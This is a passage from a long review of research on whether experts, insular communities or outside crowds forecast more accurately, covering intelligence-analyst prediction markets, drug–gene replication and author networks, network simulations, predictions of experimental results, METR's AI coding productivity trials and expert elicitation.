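### Comparing people or comparing methods

Leech and Yagudin looked for every study that compares generalist forecasters with experts and found surprisingly few. They are 99 percent confident that good forecasters beat the public and 95 percent confident that they beat simple models, but much less sure that they beat experts. In some of the studies, the experts had goals besides accuracy, or there were too few experts for a good aggregate. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

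They mainly argue that the Goldstein study's result depends on how one combines the outsiders' forecasts. The plain average of the project's forecasters was notably less accurate than the analysts' market, and the project's own prediction market was about as accurate. Only the project's best statistical method was far more accurate.

That method, called All Surveys Logit, takes recent forecasts from selected individuals and gives more weight to those with better records, more expertise and more promising test results. It then extremizes the combined forecast, moving it toward 0 or 100 percent. If several people each lean toward "yes" for different reasons, their combined evidence is stronger than any one of them realises, so their average forecast is too cautious.

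A common formula for extremizing replaces a probability f with fᵃ / [fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ]. When a is 2, a forecast of 70 percent becomes 84 percent. Suppose a group says 70 percent about a set of events, and 85 percent of them happen. The adjustment lowers the group's expected Brier score from 0.150 to 0.128 on the modern scale, a cut of 15 percent, without any new information. If only 70 percent of the events happen, the same adjustment makes the score worse, so the method works only on forecasts that are too cautious.

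Goldstein and colleagues also picked All Surveys Logit after seeing the results, which favours it, although they say several of the project's other methods came within 2 percent of it. The project's forecasters were competing on the same score that Goldstein and colleagues used for the comparison, an average over the days a question stays open. Leech and Yagudin note that forecasters can improve this score by overstating the chance of an event that would close a question early. Traders in the two markets did not have this incentive.

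Good Judgment's answer uses the fourth year, when the project first ran a market for superforecasters only. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report no statistically significant difference between that market and All Surveys Logit on the same questions. If the superforecaster market was as good as All Surveys Logit, which was 34.7 percent better than the analysts' market a year earlier, it might have beaten the analysts too. This comparison combines two years with different questions, and a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two performed equally well. But it does weaken the idea that the algorithm explains the whole gap, because superforecasters seem to have done about as well in a market without it.

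The outsiders got ahead only after the project picked out its best people or gave them more weight. No published comparison does the same for the analysts, by selecting the best 2 percent of them or by weighting and extremizing their individual forecasts. Leech and Yagudin think better aggregation explains part of the gap, but nobody has worked out how much. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied to their review that most of the research it cites doesn't involve superforecasters, and that combining superforecasters with experts works better than choosing between them.

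The two markets give the fairest comparison of the forecasters themselves, and it is remarkable that volunteers who read the news did about as well as professionals who also had classified information. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, gave some reasons for caution in a comment on the review. Secrecy limits who can take part, which leaves a classified market with too few trades. Analysts are specialists and may have been betting outside their fields, such as a Horn of Africa specialist betting on the rouble. People also tend to trust information more because it is secret, which could make a classified market less accurate.

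The comparison is weak evidence of how being close-knit affects accuracy, because the analysts' prediction market was a large crowd within an insular institution, with thousands of members, several hundred of them active. The other four teams in the tournament also recruited outsiders, and Good Judgment puts its lead over them at 35 to 72 percent, at least as wide as its lead over the analysts. How a team chose and combined its forecasters therefore mattered at least as much as whether they were outsiders.

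### The analysts' reports against their own market

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) also compared a small circle of specialists with a broad crowd, this time inside the intelligence community, where both had security clearances. The specialists were analysts from several agencies whom colleagues considered among the most expert on the topic, and 41 reports expressed their consensus. Stastny and Lehner turned statements in the reports into 99 questions and posted them on the internal market.

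The reports gave no numerical probabilities. A typical forecast might be that, "with moderate confidence," a country would be more at risk of violence. So five experienced analysts who did not use the market read the reports and estimated the probability that each seemed to imply. Their estimates missed the outcome by 0.416 on average, compared with 0.302 for the market's prices. Fresher news doesn't seem to explain the difference. When the analysts took current events into account, their error fell only to 0.394, and the market's lead was smallest on questions posted longest after the report.

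Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objects that the study measured the readers as much as the reports. The readers gave their own forecasts before opening each report, and these had a Brier score of 0.194 on the modern scale, almost the same as the market's 0.188. The probabilities they attributed to the reports scored 0.252. Mandel argues that if five people working alone could match the market, the wisdom of crowds can't explain why the market was more accurate than the reports. He also points out that market users choose which questions to answer and when, while analysts who write reports usually can't.

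Mandel found that readers' own forecasts correlated at 0.52 with the probabilities they attributed to the reports, which suggests that their opinions influenced how they read the reports. Some correlation is inevitable, since both numbers concern the same events. One reader's opinions correlated at about 0.26 even with other readers' interpretations, compared with 0.43 within the same reader, so the influence looks real but modest. The finding that readers and the market were equally accurate also depends partly on the measure, because the readers' first forecasts had an absolute error of 0.371, noticeably more than the market's prices.

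Vague wording was a bigger problem, because readers' interpretations of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that had at least two readers. A Brier score of 0.252 is also no better than the score from answering 50 percent every time. Only 18 of the 99 events happened, and both the reports and the market overestimated the events' chances. Analysts may have good reason to overestimate, since missing a war is worse than raising a false alarm, but the Brier score penalizes both errors equally.

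The study therefore favours the broad crowd over the small group of experts, although the experts never stated their probabilities. Readers did learn from the experts' analysis. In 37 cases they moved their own forecast away from what the report implied, and in 32 of those the change made the forecast more accurate. The experts had apparently described the situation well enough for readers to draw a better conclusion from it.

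### Fifteen Canadian analysts

A Canadian government unit produced much better forecasts, and its analysts did state their probabilities. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. The analyst's manager reviewed each forecast, and colleagues and other officials often did too, so the forecasts came from a small group of specialists who checked one another's work.

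In 94 percent of cases, the analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent. Their Brier score was 0.074 on the modern scale, while someone who always stated the overall frequency of events would have scored 0.240. Their forecasts explained 76 percent of the variance in outcomes, against about 20 percent for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study. Senior analysts were also better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, so experience seems to have helped. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes again found good calibration in a larger set of reports that used verbal probabilities.

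The Canadians' main fault was too little confidence, which extremizing can correct. When Mandel and Barnes applied the formula above with a = 2.2, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Extremizing therefore helped these insiders as well as the tournament's outsiders. The gain on new forecasts would probably be smaller, because Mandel and Barnes chose 2.2 as the value that best fitted these ones.

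No outsiders answered the Canadian questions, and Tetlock and Mellers doubt that the questions were hard. More than half of the forecasts were nearly certain and correct, scoring 0 or 0.01, and 96 percent looked less than a year ahead. The analysts also wrote the statements themselves, and the main analysis left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous. Counting those as partly right or wrong raises the score only to 0.090, so leaving them out doesn't explain the good result, though easy questions might.

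Tetlock and Mellers add that the tournament's best teams achieved similar Brier scores over similar periods. The table is roughly consistent with this. On the modern scale, the superforecasters scored about 0.13 in the first week of a question, 0.10 in the middle and 0.04 in the last week. The small professional unit and the small teams of selected amateurs therefore scored in the same range, but they can't be ranked on these scores because they answered different questions. Both groups stated numerical probabilities and had other people examine their reasoning.

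In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its benchmark. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from them.

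## Drug and gene research: tightly connected fields and reliable findings

The intelligence studies compared groups that differed in secrecy, selection and method as well as in how closely their members were connected, and nobody measured those connections. In biomedicine, researchers can measure them from author lists. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, asked whether claims about drugs and genes hold up better when they come from separate teams than from the same few people. Everyone they studied is a domain expert, so the study compares closely connected experts with loosely connected ones and includes no lay crowd.

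A paper reporting that a drug raises the activity of a gene implies that the next laboratory to try the drug will see a rise too. Checking the claim against a separate experiment tests that implied prediction. Published findings are not themselves forecasts, however, because they describe past experiments, and they don't include the probabilities needed to calculate a Brier score.

### Checking 51,292 claims against robots

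The claims came from the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, a curated collection of published findings about chemicals and genes. A typical entry is that benzo(a)pyrene decreases the expression of the gene SLC22A3, meaning that cells make less RNA from it. Danchev and colleagues matched these entries with data from LINCS L1000, a US programme in which robots exposed cells to thousands of compounds and recorded how gene activity changed. The overlap contained 51,292 claims from 3,363 articles, covering 605 drugs and 9,123 genes.

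A claim counted as replicated if the robots' data pointed in the same direction as the paper, up or down, regardless of the size of the effect. Guessing would therefore succeed about half the time. The robots' results matched 55.6 percent of claims, compared with 50.3 percent when the researchers shuffled those results at random.

The claims matched the robots' data slightly more often than guessing would, partly because many drugs had different effects in different cells or at different doses. For 41 percent of the claims, the data showed a clear overall effect across conditions. The researchers used only these claims for the rest of the analysis, and 60.4 percent of them matched. The table shows how much more often than chance these claims matched.

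| Support in the literature | Average number of confirming papers | Gain over chance (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Mostly 1 | 19.0% (16.9 to 21.2) |
| Moderate | About 2 | 16.2% (9.8 to 22.9) |
| High | 3.3 | 34.5% (20.2 to 50.3) |
| Very high | 6.9 | 45.5% (21.8 to 74.2) |

A second confirming paper doesn't seem to make a claim more reliable, but several more make it considerably more so. About 60 percent of claims with low support matched the robots' results, compared with about 72 percent of claims with high or very high support.

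eLife's press release, *Decentralising science may lead to more reliable results*, gives 19 and 45 percent as the shares of claims that the robots verified, but these figures are gains over a baseline of about half. The gains would equal the shares of sound claims if every sound claim matched the robots' data and every worthless one matched half the time. For example, if 20 claims in 100 were sound, those 20 and half of the other 80 would match, for a total of 60, which is 20 percent more than the 50 expected by chance. This assumes that the robots never err. Random errors in their data would pull every rate toward 50 percent, so the true share of sound claims is probably higher than the gains suggest.

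### Measuring how closely the authors were connected

To study communities, Danchev and colleagues used 2,493 claims from 1,282 articles, each addressed by more than one paper. Each claim had a clear effect in the robots' data, and the papers on it mostly agreed on the effect's direction. The "community" for a claim was everyone who had published on it, 23.5 people on average.

The researchers measured author overlap by comparing every pair of papers on the same claim. If two papers have five authors each and share two of them, there are eight different people, and the overlap is 2/8, or 0.25. They then subtracted the average overlap across all pairs from one to get an independence score, which is 1 if no two papers share an author and 0 if every paper has the same authors. They calculated the same score for laboratory methods, using a vocabulary of 3,074 terms, and for the earlier papers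 each paper cited.

The indicator of centralisation was the Gini coefficient, which is better known from income statistics. Here it measures how unequally a claim's papers are spread among their authors. It is zero if every author wrote the same number of papers, and rises when a few authors appear on most of the papers while the rest appear on one. These measures capture two parts of insularity, internal ties and shared sources, but not selective entry.

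Pairs of papers that shared an author reported the same direction of effect 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for papers by separate teams. Yet claims from overlapping teams matched the robots' results less often. The odds of a match were about six times as high for claims whose authors overlapped least as for those whose authors overlapped most. The odds ratios for independence of methods and of reading were similar.

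The odds ratio for centralisation was 0.36. If a claim from the least centralised community had an 80 percent chance of matching, one from the most centralised community would have about a 59 percent chance. When the researchers put all the measures into one model, centralisation and the amount of published support accounted for most of what the other measures had explained. People who publish together also tend to use the same methods and cite the same papers, so the data can't show which of these matters most.

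Among claims with many supporting papers, the predicted probability of matching was about 45 percent higher for those from decentralised communities than for those from centralised ones. A claim supported by many papers, all from one centralised community, was predicted to be about as likely to match as a claim from a single paper. These are predictions from a fitted model, not observed rates, but the association held when the researchers removed the 26 claims with ten or more findings, and again when they removed 796 claims that all came from the same pair of papers.

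The formula for a group's average error predicts this pattern when errors are highly correlated. Seven papers from one circle can provide little more information than one paper, just as the twenty insiders in the building-project example were equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

### Do outside laboratories pick the safer claims?

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, accepted the correlation but doubted the causal conclusion. Outside laboratories may prefer to repeat results that hold under many conditions. Those results would then have support from independent papers and match the robots' data, even if independence did not make the research more reliable.

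The most relevant check is that the analysis includes only drug effects that were clear across the conditions in the robotic experiments. The model relating centralisation to published support also adjusts for how much each effect varied between conditions. Centralised and decentralised communities were therefore both studying effects that looked fairly general, at least in the cells used in those experiments. But a laboratory studying an unusual cell type could report a result that is correct for that cell type and still differs from the overall robotic result.

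Danchev replied to Gelman that if centralised groups were left with the less general results, their papers would often conflict, but they almost never did. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a group that repeats its experiment in the same cells with the same methods will get the same answer even if the effect occurs nowhere else. His co-author Evans objected that outside laboratories can't "magically know" in advance which claims are right. But they may not need to know this if they prefer drugs with strong and familiar effects.

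Another result partly supports Gelman's explanation. For claims that eventually gained high or very high support, the first published paper already matched the robots' data 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for claims that stayed with a single paper. The well-supported claims were better from the start, so some selection occurred. Danchev and colleagues suggest that much of it happens when laboratories fail to confirm a claim and don't publish the failure. A test of Gelman's explanation would need to separate claims that outsiders repeated from claims that the original group repeated, which this comparison doesn't do.

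During peer review, the researchers agreed that they had found only an association and reworded several causal statements, but their abstract still recommends policies to decentralise collaboration. There is good evidence that agreement within a close group deserves less weight than agreement between separate groups, but much weaker evidence that breaking up a close group would make its members' work more reliable.

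### How sharing every result can mislead a field

Danchev and colleagues based their hypothesis partly on computer simulations by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. In his model, scientists can all reach the same wrong conclusion even though they are honest, reason correctly and feel no pressure to conform.

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives the example of four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Each tests the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests happen to go slightly against it, with each result 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment were worse.

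| Researcher | Belief before | Belief after seeing both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 46% |

Now all four think the old treatment is better. Nobody tests the new one again, and since testing the old treatment provides no information about the new one, they never discover their mistake. If D had seen only her own result, her confidence in the new treatment would have fallen to 56 percent. She would have kept testing it, and later results could have corrected the error. With these numbers, two misleading results in a row happen 16 percent of the time.

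Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds. Groups in which everyone saw every result settled fastest but were the most likely to settle on the worse option. Groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw only two neighbours' results, were slower but more reliable. In simulations of the model with ten researchers and a new treatment that succeeds 50.1 percent of the time against 50 percent for the old, groups settled on the better treatment about 89 percent of the time with full sharing and 97 percent in a ring.

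Zollman's model is an imperfect match for the drug data. When Zollman compared every possible network of six researchers, reliability fell as the number of connections rose, but it didn't depend on whether a few people had far more connections than others. In the drug data, inequality between authors was one of the strongest predictors. The researchers in the model also go wrong by abandoning a good option and collecting no more evidence about it, while the centralised drug communities kept publishing papers that confirmed their claims. Selective publication or shared methods would explain that better than the model does.

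### A result for hard problems only

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with a much wider range of settings and found that the advantage of sharing less usually disappears. Zollman had made the two treatments almost equally effective. With ten researchers who each run 1,000 trials a round, raising the new treatment's success rate from 50.1 to 51 percent cuts the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points, and raising it to 52.5 percent eliminates the advantage.

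Larger groups also gain little from sharing less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, full sharing leads to the right answer 99.12 percent of the time and the ring 100 percent, but the ring takes 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for full sharing. Sharing less helps noticeably only when the group is small, each batch of data is small and the options are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse, so in this model full sharing either lowers accuracy or makes no detectable difference.

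They also propose better remedies for hard problems than keeping scientists apart. Some researchers could keep testing the option that looks worse, or researchers across the field could require more data before accepting or rejecting a theory. In their 2016 preprint, they called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation", a phrase missing from the published abstract. Zollman now accepts that difficulty matters. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), he writes that diverse behaviour has little benefit on easy problems, and that ways of preserving it can slow a group down or polarise it. He also cites experiments in which limiting information sometimes improved human groups' search for a solution.

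Drug–gene research may well be a hard problem in this sense. Its communities averaged about two dozen authors, and 89 percent of its claims had only one supporting paper. But Rosenstock and colleagues caution that nobody knows which real communities resemble which model.

The model applies even less directly to forecasting, because it depends on researchers choosing what evidence to collect. People who forecast an election will learn the result whatever they believe. A community that forecasts the success of its own research is closer to Zollman's model, since members who give up on an approach may never find out whether it would have worked.

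### When a leading scientist dies

Both the drug study and the model take the community's members as given. In practice, who works on a question depends partly on who is already there. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares biomedical subfields after the deaths of 452 eminent scientists who were still active in research with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive. The state of a subfield is unlikely to cause a death, so this is much stronger causal evidence than a comparison of communities that formed on their own.

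After a scientist died, the number of papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison subfields, and the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They addressed its central questions but drew on newer work from other areas. The number of their papers in the most-cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, while the number with below-average citations hardly changed.

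The leading scientists don't seem to have used formal power to keep outsiders away. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on panels that judged grant applications at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, and three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge such prominent figures, since the growth was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist.

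Close ties may have kept outsiders away even after an eminent scientist died. Among subfields that had lost one of the more eminent scientists, outside papers rose by about 14 percent where co-authorship was loosely connected and 7 percent where it was tightly connected. The difference was not statistically significant, though two measures of a subfield's intellectual narrowness showed the same pattern. Similarly, Danchev and colleagues found in the drug data that when the first team to confirm a claim shared authors with the team that proposed it, the community around that claim ended up more centralised. Part of this effect is arithmetic, because the overlapping papers count toward the measure of centralisation.

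Azoulay and colleagues measured publications and citations, which do not show whether the newcomers' findings were more reliable than the insiders'. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so their work in the new subfield replaced work elsewhere. The researchers also note that gatekeeping may help a young field by letting its members build on shared methods. Still, if a prominent insider can deter outsiders from publishing, the agreement in a field's literature partly reflects who chose to work there, and a reader who counts supporting papers will overestimate how many independent judgments support a claim.

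## Researchers predicting results in their own field

Published findings only imply forecasts, but researchers sometimes explicitly predict an experiment's results. When outsiders, including non-researchers, predict the results of the same experiment, comparing the two groups can show whether belonging to the field improves accuracy.

### Predicting how hard people will work

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, made this comparison with a simple task. They paid 9,861 online workers a dollar each to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes and score as many points as they could. Each worker saw one of 18 versions of the instructions, which differed in little more than one paragraph. Some versions offered a bonus for every 100 points, while others used incentives such as a comparison with other workers or a donation to charity.

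Forecasters learned the average score for three of the versions (no bonus, one cent and ten cents per 100 points) and predicted it for the other 15. They included 208 academics, 147 PhD students in economics, 158 undergraduates, 160 MBA students and 762 online workers who had not taken part in the original experiment.

The academics were fairly close to an insular community. DellaVigna and Pope found most of them through the programmes and guest lists of behavioural economics conferences, then dropped anyone neither of them had a connection to. But each academic forecast alone, so the study tests the value of expertise without testing how contact between experts affects their forecasts.

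The academics' average forecast was good. It correlated at 0.77 with the actual scores and missed them by about 5 percent. Individual academics did much worse, and 96 percent of them were less accurate than the group's average.

| Number of academics averaged | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 169 |
| 5 | 114 |
| 20 | 99 |
| 208 | 93 |

Averaging five forecasts gives nearly three-quarters of the improvement from averaging all 208. Adding more than 20 gains almost nothing, because the remaining error is common to the group. For example, the academics' average missed by more than 200 points on a version with very low pay. DellaVigna and Pope suggest that such errors might come from a shared misreading of the literature or from an unusual experimental result.

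It was hard to identify in advance which academics would be most accurate. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and the least-cited academics were the most accurate. Having written a paper on the motive behind a particular version didn't help, and the estimate ruled out a benefit of more than 9 points, about 5 percent of a typical academic's error. Accuracy was about the same among psychologists, behavioural economists and other economists, and between academics who had and hadn't run studies on the same online platform.

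The academics predicted that highly cited colleagues would be more accurate and PhD students less accurate, and both predictions were wrong. In the network experiments, discussion improved a group's average estimate when the more accurate members had more influence. A field that defers to its most cited members would not get that benefit on questions like these.

### Getting the order right and the level wrong

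The academics had a lower average error than the people without training in the field. Undergraduates were somewhat less accurate, MBA students clearly less accurate, and online workers much less accurate.

The gap disappears when forecasters only have to rank the 15 versions. DellaVigna and Pope measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for one unrelated to the truth. Individual academics, undergraduates, MBA students and online workers all averaged around 0.4, but PhD students did better. When the researchers averaged each group's forecasts first, the academics scored 0.83 and the online workers 0.95. The size of the online crowd doesn't explain its lead, since random samples of 208 online workers still scored 0.94.

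The online workers' problem was a shared tendency to guess too low. A quarter of them put the overall average at least 200 points too low, which almost no academic did. DellaVigna and Pope think the starting position of the on-screen sliders may have pulled their answers down. Someone whose 15 forecasts are all exactly 200 points too low has a large error but still ranks the results perfectly.

Which group to ask therefore depends on the decision. A charity choosing between two letters to donors only needs to know which works better, and a crowd of online workers can apparently predict that well enough. To decide whether the better letter is worth the postage, the charity also needs to know the size of the effect, and the academics had a real advantage in predicting that.

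Selecting forecasters narrowed that advantage too. DellaVigna and Pope used people's effort, confidence and accuracy on one version to predict who would do well on the others. The top fifth of undergraduates and PhD students chosen this way were individually 15 percent more accurate than the academics, and the best online workers roughly matched the academics. As in the intelligence tournament, a short record of past accuracy predicted performance better than credentials did.

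Forecasters were predicting results for an unusual task, pressing two keys for ten minutes, and spent about 20 minutes or less on the survey. Chicago Booth describes a later study in which DellaVigna and Pope changed the participants' demographics and replaced the key-pressing with a coding exercise, and got similar results. The effects of the incentives therefore don't seem specific to one task. Experts could still have a larger advantage where institutional detail matters, and DellaVigna and Pope give health insurance as an example.

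### Social scientists against simple rules

Societal trends are a harder test because nobody controls the conditions. In a large project by the Forecasting Collaborative, social scientists' forecasts were on average no more accurate than simple statistical models or the aggregate forecasts of 802 members of the public (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023, *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*).

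The models were very simple and used no theory of why a measure changes. If a yearly measure has been 10, 12 and 14, the historical mean predicts 12 for next year, a random walk predicts the latest value, 14, and a straight line through the points predicts 16. Tetlock's political experts had also failed to beat rules of this kind.

The typical scientist may still forecast better than the typical member of the public, even though scientists only tied with the public's aggregate forecast, because averaging removes much of the error in individual forecasts. In the key-pressing study, averaging the forecasts of just five academics cut the error by a third.

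Grossmann and colleagues found higher accuracy among scientists who had expertise in the subject they were forecasting, were interdisciplinary, used simpler models and based their predictions on past data. The benefit of subject expertise seems to conflict with DellaVigna and Pope's result, possibly because DellaVigna and Pope gave every forecaster the same three benchmark scores, whereas someone forecasting a social trend has to know which past data to look at. Grossmann and colleagues' findings are associations, though, and people who consult past data may be more careful in other ways.

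### Will the result replicate?

Dreber and colleagues in 2015 and Camerer and colleagues in 2016 set up prediction markets and surveys in which researchers forecast whether dozens of published findings in psychology and experimental economics would replicate. According to DellaVigna and Pope, the forecasts correlated with which findings replicated, so the researchers could evidently tell stronger findings from weaker ones to some extent. Neither project systematically compared the researchers with non-experts, so the results don't show that outsiders would have done worse.

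Cancer researchers did badly on a similar question in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, 2017), which asked them about attempts to repeat mouse experiments from prominent studies. The 196 scientists gave a 75 percent chance of a similarly significant result and a 50 percent chance of an effect of the same size, according to The Scientist's *Preclinical Cancer Studies Not as Reproducible as Thought*, but all six replications failed.

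A forecaster who said 75 percent all six times would have a Brier score of 0.56, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50 percent each time. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if each experiment had a 75 percent chance of success and the outcomes were independent, all six would fail about once in 4,000 tries. Independence is doubtful, however, since a single project organised the replications and a common difficulty could have affected several of them. Benjamin and colleagues leave open whether the scientists overrated the original studies or underestimated how hard it is to repeat a laboratory experiment from its written protocol.

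Experts did not consistently beat trainees in this study, and topic expertise didn't improve forecasts. Researchers with a higher h-index, a measure of how much a person has published and how often that work is cited, were more accurate. DellaVigna and Pope found the opposite for citations, so it is hard to recommend either famous or obscure researchers as forecasters in general.

The markets and the cancer study also differ partly because of how accuracy was measured. Forecasters can achieve a high correlation with outcomes by ranking findings correctly, even if all their probabilities are too high. No experiment in the cancer study replicated, so ranking could not be scored and accuracy depended only on how low the forecasts were. The cancer researchers might have done respectably if some of the experiments had replicated, and the market traders might have looked overconfident on a set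 of findings that all failed.

### Economists, AI researchers and programmers on AI coding tools

In 2025, three groups made the same wrong prediction about AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of AI tools by METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The participants were 16 experienced open-source programmers working on large software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed tasks they already wanted to do, and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

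The researchers collected forecasts from the developers and from two groups of experts, one in economics and one in machine learning. The economists were mostly academics and PhD students, and the machine-learning experts came from leading AI companies and universities. Both expert groups received detailed information about the study and were paid according to their accuracy.

| Group | Expected change in time with AI | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
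|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| 16 developers, before the tasks | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| 16 developers, after the study | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The interval around the measured result runs from 2 to 39 percent more time, so even its lower end is far from every forecast. The developers, who knew the projects and would do the work, came closest but still predicted that it would take less time. Although AI is their own field, machine-learning experts were no more accurate than economists.

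The two expert groups may have made nearly the same forecast because they relied on similar evidence. Two earlier experiments on coding tasks had found time savings of 56 and 21 percent, with a midpoint of 38.5. Nobody recorded how the experts reached their figures, so the match between that midpoint and their forecasts may be a coincidence. If they did start from such studies, they used a sensible base rate but took it from the wrong kind of task. One of the experiments asked people to write a very basic web server, whereas METR's developers worked on mature projects averaging more than a million lines of code.

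Like the online workers in the key-pressing study, the developers predicted the order of outcomes better than their absolute size. Their estimates of how long each task would take with AI correlated at 0.64 with the actual times. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time, and the slowdown grew as the saving they expected shrank. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a similar pattern in later data. The estimated speed-up was 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving and 6 percent overall.

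All 88 experts missed in the same direction, but this was only one question, so it provides little evidence about how they would do on twenty others.

### What METR measured later

The slowdown applies only to the AI tools of the first half of 2025, and tools have changed a great deal since then. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report on a second experiment, which began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (interval: 38 percent less to 9 percent more). For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4 percent less time (interval: 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

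METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The tasks with the largest time savings were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR thinks the developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than they had been a year before.

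Other methods give larger estimates but have their own problems. An analysis by METR (2026) of seven staff members' work with a coding agent in January 2026 estimated that the agent cut the time needed by a factor of about 1.5 to 13, which its author calls a soft upper bound on the real gain. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a November pilot in which people using the newer model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot had no group working without AI, so this 1.8-fold speed-up only compares one AI model with another.

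People who expect a technology to help can be right about its direction and still badly misjudge its current effect. The experts' forecasts of 38 or 39 percent were wrong by almost 60 percentage points for the trial, which tested early-2025 tools, but they may well be right, or too low, for the tools of late 2026.

### Feedback, base rates and a stake in the result

In these studies, the best-supported explanation for accurate forecasts is access to useful base rates. DellaVigna and Pope's academics saw three results from the experiment they were forecasting, and their average forecast was off by only 5 percent. Among the social scientists, those who used past data did better. But the online workers saw the same three benchmarks and still guessed too low, so forecasters also need to know how to use a base rate. If the experts in METR's trial relied on earlier coding studies, their forecasts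 show that a precise figure from dissimilar cases can mislead everyone who knows it.

Feedback probably matters as well, but hardly any of these forecasters received it. The developers had used AI for months and still believed after the trial that it had saved them time. One reason may be that a programmer does each task only once, so someone who finishes in 90 minutes with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it. Without that comparison, experience builds confidence but doesn't correct errors. Cancer researchers may face a similar problem if, as Danchev and colleagues suspect, laboratories often don't publish their failures to repeat a result.

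Feedback may help experts correct their estimates, though the evidence is slight. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work between 1.4-fold and 2-fold, depending on the question. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement and corrected for it. They may also have overcorrected, or simply do different work, and nobody measured the true figure for any respondent.

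The evidence on personal stake is much more mixed. Cancer researchers, who have an obvious interest in believing their field's results, overestimated how well those results would replicate. But the psychologists and economists in the replication markets were also judging their own fields, and their forecasts tracked the outcomes. In METR's trial, the economists had less reason than AI company employees to want the tools to succeed, yet they were just as optimistic. A stake in the result may make forecasts worse, but these studies can't separate its effect from that of the evidence that forecasters with and without a stake had both read. A better test would be to have researchers forecast replications of their own papers and of comparable papers by strangers.

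## Expert elicitation on wind power costs and Covid-19

The researchers in the previous studies mostly gave a single best guess. A government planning a power grid or preparing for an epidemic also needs to know how far off that guess might be. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for asking specialists for both a best guess and a range that expresses their uncertainty. Analysts use it when data are scarce or when the future may differ from the past. They can later compare the ranges with the outcomes to see whether the experts were too confident or too cautious.

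### From percentiles to a combined forecast

The organisers first choose experts, often on the advice of other people in the field. Many elicitations involve long interviews with fewer than 20 experts, according to *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016). A typical panel is therefore small and selective, like an insular community, though its members may have little contact with one another.

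Each expert then describes an unknown quantity with percentiles, usually the 5th, 50th and 95th. Suppose an expert estimates how many of 1,000 chickens carry salmonella and answers 20, 60 and 200. The expert sees a 5 percent chance that the true number is below 20, an even chance that it is above 60, and a 5 percent chance that it is above 200. The span from 20 to 200 is a 90 percent range, meaning that such ranges should contain the true value nine times in ten.

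The simplest way to combine the answers is to give every expert the same weight. The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, instead weights experts by how well they answer test questions. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* explains that these questions are closely related to the real ones, but that the organisers know the answers or will learn them during the study.

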